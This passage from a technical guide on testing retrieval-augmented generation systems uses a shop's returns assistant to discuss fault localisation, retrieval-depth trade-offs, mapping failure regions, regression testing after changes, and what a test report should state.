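Naveed and colleagues built RAGLog, a tool that looks for faulty stages in the logs and doesn't need reference answers. In runs with a wrong answer and at least one faulty stage, the earliest stage it flagged was the earliest faulty one 78% of the time, compared with 59% for the coding agent Claude Code and 55% for Codex. It also flagged a stage in about 14% of runs that had no fault. At half a cent per run, checking all 10,000 of the shop's runs would cost about $50. The team could then reserve the swaps for failures it plans to repair.

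Swaps are less reliable in systems that search several times before answering, because the first result influences the next search. Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026), in *When Failures Propagate*, planted a false fact at a known step and let GPT-4o-mini or Claude Haiku 4.5 continue from there. In 51 failures with the false fact at the second step, repairing one step and holding the others fixed identified the right step 59% of the time. A judge model that only read the record was right 49% of the time, which was not a statistically significant difference. Repairing a step and letting the system redo all the later ones identified the right step only 14% of the time. This method started by repairing the first step, and redoing the later steps probably removed the false fact from the second, so the method wrongly identified the first step as the cause.

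### What happens when the settings change?

If the retriever misses a chunk, an obvious repair is to raise *k*. Muthyam (2026), in *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measured what this does to the rest of the system, using 500 questions about encyclopaedia paragraphs. These are averages over four chunk sizes, with and without re-ranking:

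| *k* | Right paragraph retrieved | Answer in the prompt | Answer exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72.6% | 69.9% | 45.5% |
| 3 | 77.8% | 74.9% | 48.1% |
| 4 | 80.7% | 77.8% | 40.8% |
| 5 | 83.4% | 79.6% | 36.7% |

Retrieval improved with every increase in *k*, but answers got worse after *k* = 3, so a tester who measured only retrieval would have chosen the worst setting for answers. At *k* = 5, for at least 43% of the questions, the prompt contained the answer but the system still did not answer exactly right.

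The size of the drop probably doesn't carry over to current systems. The generator was FLAN-T5-base, a small, older model, and the program cut off its input at 512 tokens. The prompt placed the question after the passages, so an overlong prompt may have lost the question. This would explain the oddest result. With *k* = 5 and chunks of 120 tokens, 81.8% of prompts contained the answer but only 19.6% of the generator's answers were right, whereas chunks of 140 tokens gave 45.4%. A team that raises *k* should check the final prompt for missing text before concluding that the extra passages distracted the generator.

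Chunk size also determined which questions had an answer that any retriever could find. The program split paragraphs without overlap and discarded very short chunks. This lost the answers to 23 of the 500 questions when chunks were 80 tokens long, but only three when they were 140.

Muthyam also replaced retrieved chunks at random with unrelated ones. As the replacement rate rose from 10% to 30%, retrieval of the right paragraph fell from 71.1% to 56.1% and exactly right answers fell from 42.1% to 33.9%. The ratio of exactly right answers to correct retrievals stayed near 0.6, which suggests that the unrelated chunks did harm mainly by displacing useful ones.

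Across three random seeds at a replacement rate of 20%, the share of exactly right answers had a standard deviation of 0.6 to 1.4 percentage points. The generator always chose its most probable next token, so this variation came from which chunks the program replaced. Drawing a different 500 questions would add a standard error of about 2.2 points. A team comparing two settings should therefore use the same questions for both and not treat a one-point difference as strong evidence that one setting is better.

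### How far does a failure extend?

To find the limits of the headphones failure, the team starts from the confirmed question and changes one feature at a time. At each step, the team runs ten wordings three times each, and people check the verdicts.

| Change to the question | Wrong answers in 30 runs |
|---|---|
| None, only reworded | 27 |
| No longer asks about the refund date | 4 |
| No longer asks about postage | 7 |
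| Also asks whether the shop accepts the return | 2 |
| Cosmetics instead of headphones | 25 |
| Swimwear instead of headphones | 22 |
| Headphones still unopened | 0 |
| Slang | 28 |

The expected answer has to change along with the question. If the headphones are unopened, the assistant is right to explain the refund, so the reply that failed in the first row now passes.

With a threshold of 50%, the team can describe the region as questions in which the customer has opened headphones, cosmetics or swimwear, asks both who pays the postage and when the refund arrives, and doesn't ask whether the shop accepts the return. The tone makes no difference. With a threshold of 10%, the region would also include questions that ask about only postage or only the refund date, but its boundary would be less certain, because four failures in 30 independent runs are compatible with a rate anywhere from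 4% to 31%, and three runs of the same wording aren't fully independent.

Changing one feature at a time can miss combinations, so the team tests the description on new questions. A colleague who hasn't seen the search writes 20 questions that fit the description and 20 that break exactly one of its conditions. The colleague can do this because the description doesn't mention vectors or similarity scores, so anyone can tell whether a question fits. The assistant fails 17 of the 20 questions that fit and two of the 20 that don't, which supports the description. These 40 runs and the 240 in the table leave 200 for finding the boundaries of the other three regions.

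Since the retriever causes this failure, the team can also map the region in more detail with little compute, by running the retriever alone on thousands of variations and recording when chunk 13 drops out of the top three. This would reveal nothing about the delivery failure, because there the chunk is always in the top three.

### What to rerun after a change

*RAGOps* (2025) recommends testing a changed part first, then the component it belongs to, and finally the whole system. This can save the shop many runs. If a stored question still retrieves the same chunks after a page has changed, with the same text and in the same order, the generator receives the same prompt, so the team doesn't need new answers, though it still has to check whether the correct answer has changed.

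| Change | What to rerun | What else to do |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Retrieval for all stored questions; answers wherever the prompt changed | Update expected answers; write seeds from new and edited chunks |
| Chunking | Retrieval and answers for all stored questions | Check that rules and their exceptions are still together; restart chunk coverage |
| Embedding model | Retrieval for all stored questions; answers wherever the prompt changed | Restart chunk coverage; recalculate distances that used the old model |
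| Generator | Answers to all stored questions; retrieval too if the model rewrites questions | Run a new search, since the new model may fail elsewhere |

After any of these changes, the shop also needs a new random sample of customer questions, because the old estimate applies to the old version. Kim and colleagues add that chunk coverage is not meant for comparing configurations. A rise from 88% to 92% after a change in chunk size doesn't show that the tests have improved, because the two percentages are measured over different chunks.

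*RAGFlip* (2026) warns that a new retriever with better overall results can fail on queries that used to succeed, so the shop should compare versions question by question instead of relying on an average.

Comparing two versions of a system requires at least two runs per question on each version. In *Same Agent, Different Answers*, Ning and Li (2026) enlarged a collection of web pages about sevenfold and kept the rest of the system fixed, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the generator. Across 400 questions, 21.1% of answer pairs with one answer from each collection differed in meaning. But 10.9% of pairs differed even when both answers came from the same collection, so only about half of the apparent change was due to the new documents. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points, because gains and losses nearly cancelled out. On 40 questions, the system gave one answer in both runs before the change and a different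 answer in both runs after it, and a person should read these first.

The judge model needs to be checked again when its version changes. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) reports that moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 nearly doubled overall agreement but lost some correct verdicts, a regression rate of 6.7%. For the move from Gemini 2.5 Flash to its successor 3.5, the rate was 4.8% with a simple prompt and 11.5% with a detailed rubric. These models judged the relevance of passages, not the correctness of answers. Still, a team that upgrades its judge and generator together could not tell which of them changed the failure count.

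After a repair, the first step is to rerun the old failing questions, but they test the repair only partly. Suppose the shop adds a sentence to the prompt: "We do not take back opened headphones." The old headphones questions now all pass, but 16 of 20 new questions about opened cosmetics and swimwear still fail, because the repair covers only headphones. In four of 20 questions about unopened headphones, the assistant also refuses a return it used to accept. Putting chunk 13 into the prompt for every question about returns might fix the whole region of failing questions, but the team would have to check that it doesn't push out another chunk the customer needs.

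A test of the repair should include new questions that fit the description of the failing region, questions just outside it, and a sample of questions that passed before. Some old failures will pass by chance, so one successful rerun of each is weak evidence that the repair worked.

### What a test report should state

A reader should be able to repeat the test and tell which numbers describe the search and which describe customers. The team should keep every question with its retrieved chunks, final prompt, answer and verdict, including those that passed. Coverage needs particular care because the team partly chooses which chunks to include in the denominator. Kim and colleagues point out that some chunks may be boilerplate or outside the system's task. If the shop's tests retrieve 88 of 100 chunks and the team excludes six copyright notices that no question retrieved, coverage rises from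 88% to 94% without any new tests.

| Item | The shop's entry |
|---|---|
| System and date | Versions of the documents, embedding model, generator and prompt; chunk size; *k* = 3 |
| Search space | Single questions in English about ten subjects, in five types; documents and settings fixed; no conversations |
| Seeds | 100 from chunks, 100 from customer logs, 20 on missing content |
| Budget | 6,000 runs for the search (2,000 questions, three runs each), 1,000 for confirmation, swaps and delimiting, 3,000 for customer questions |
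| Failure | Contradicts a current page or omits a rule the customer needs; a question counts as failing if at least five of ten fresh runs fail |
| Oracle accuracy | After the search, people confirmed 18 of 40 reported questions; in the customer sample, 45 of 192 reported answers were wrong, as were none of 300 passes |
| Coverage | 88 of 100 chunks retrieved; 46 of 50 cells visited; confirmed failures in 6 of 50 cells |
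| Failures found | Four regions, each with a description, a failure rate and the component at fault |
| Estimate for use | 45 confirmed wrong answers to 3,000 random customer questions (1.5%); upper limit 3.2% with 95% confidence, for this version and this month's customers |
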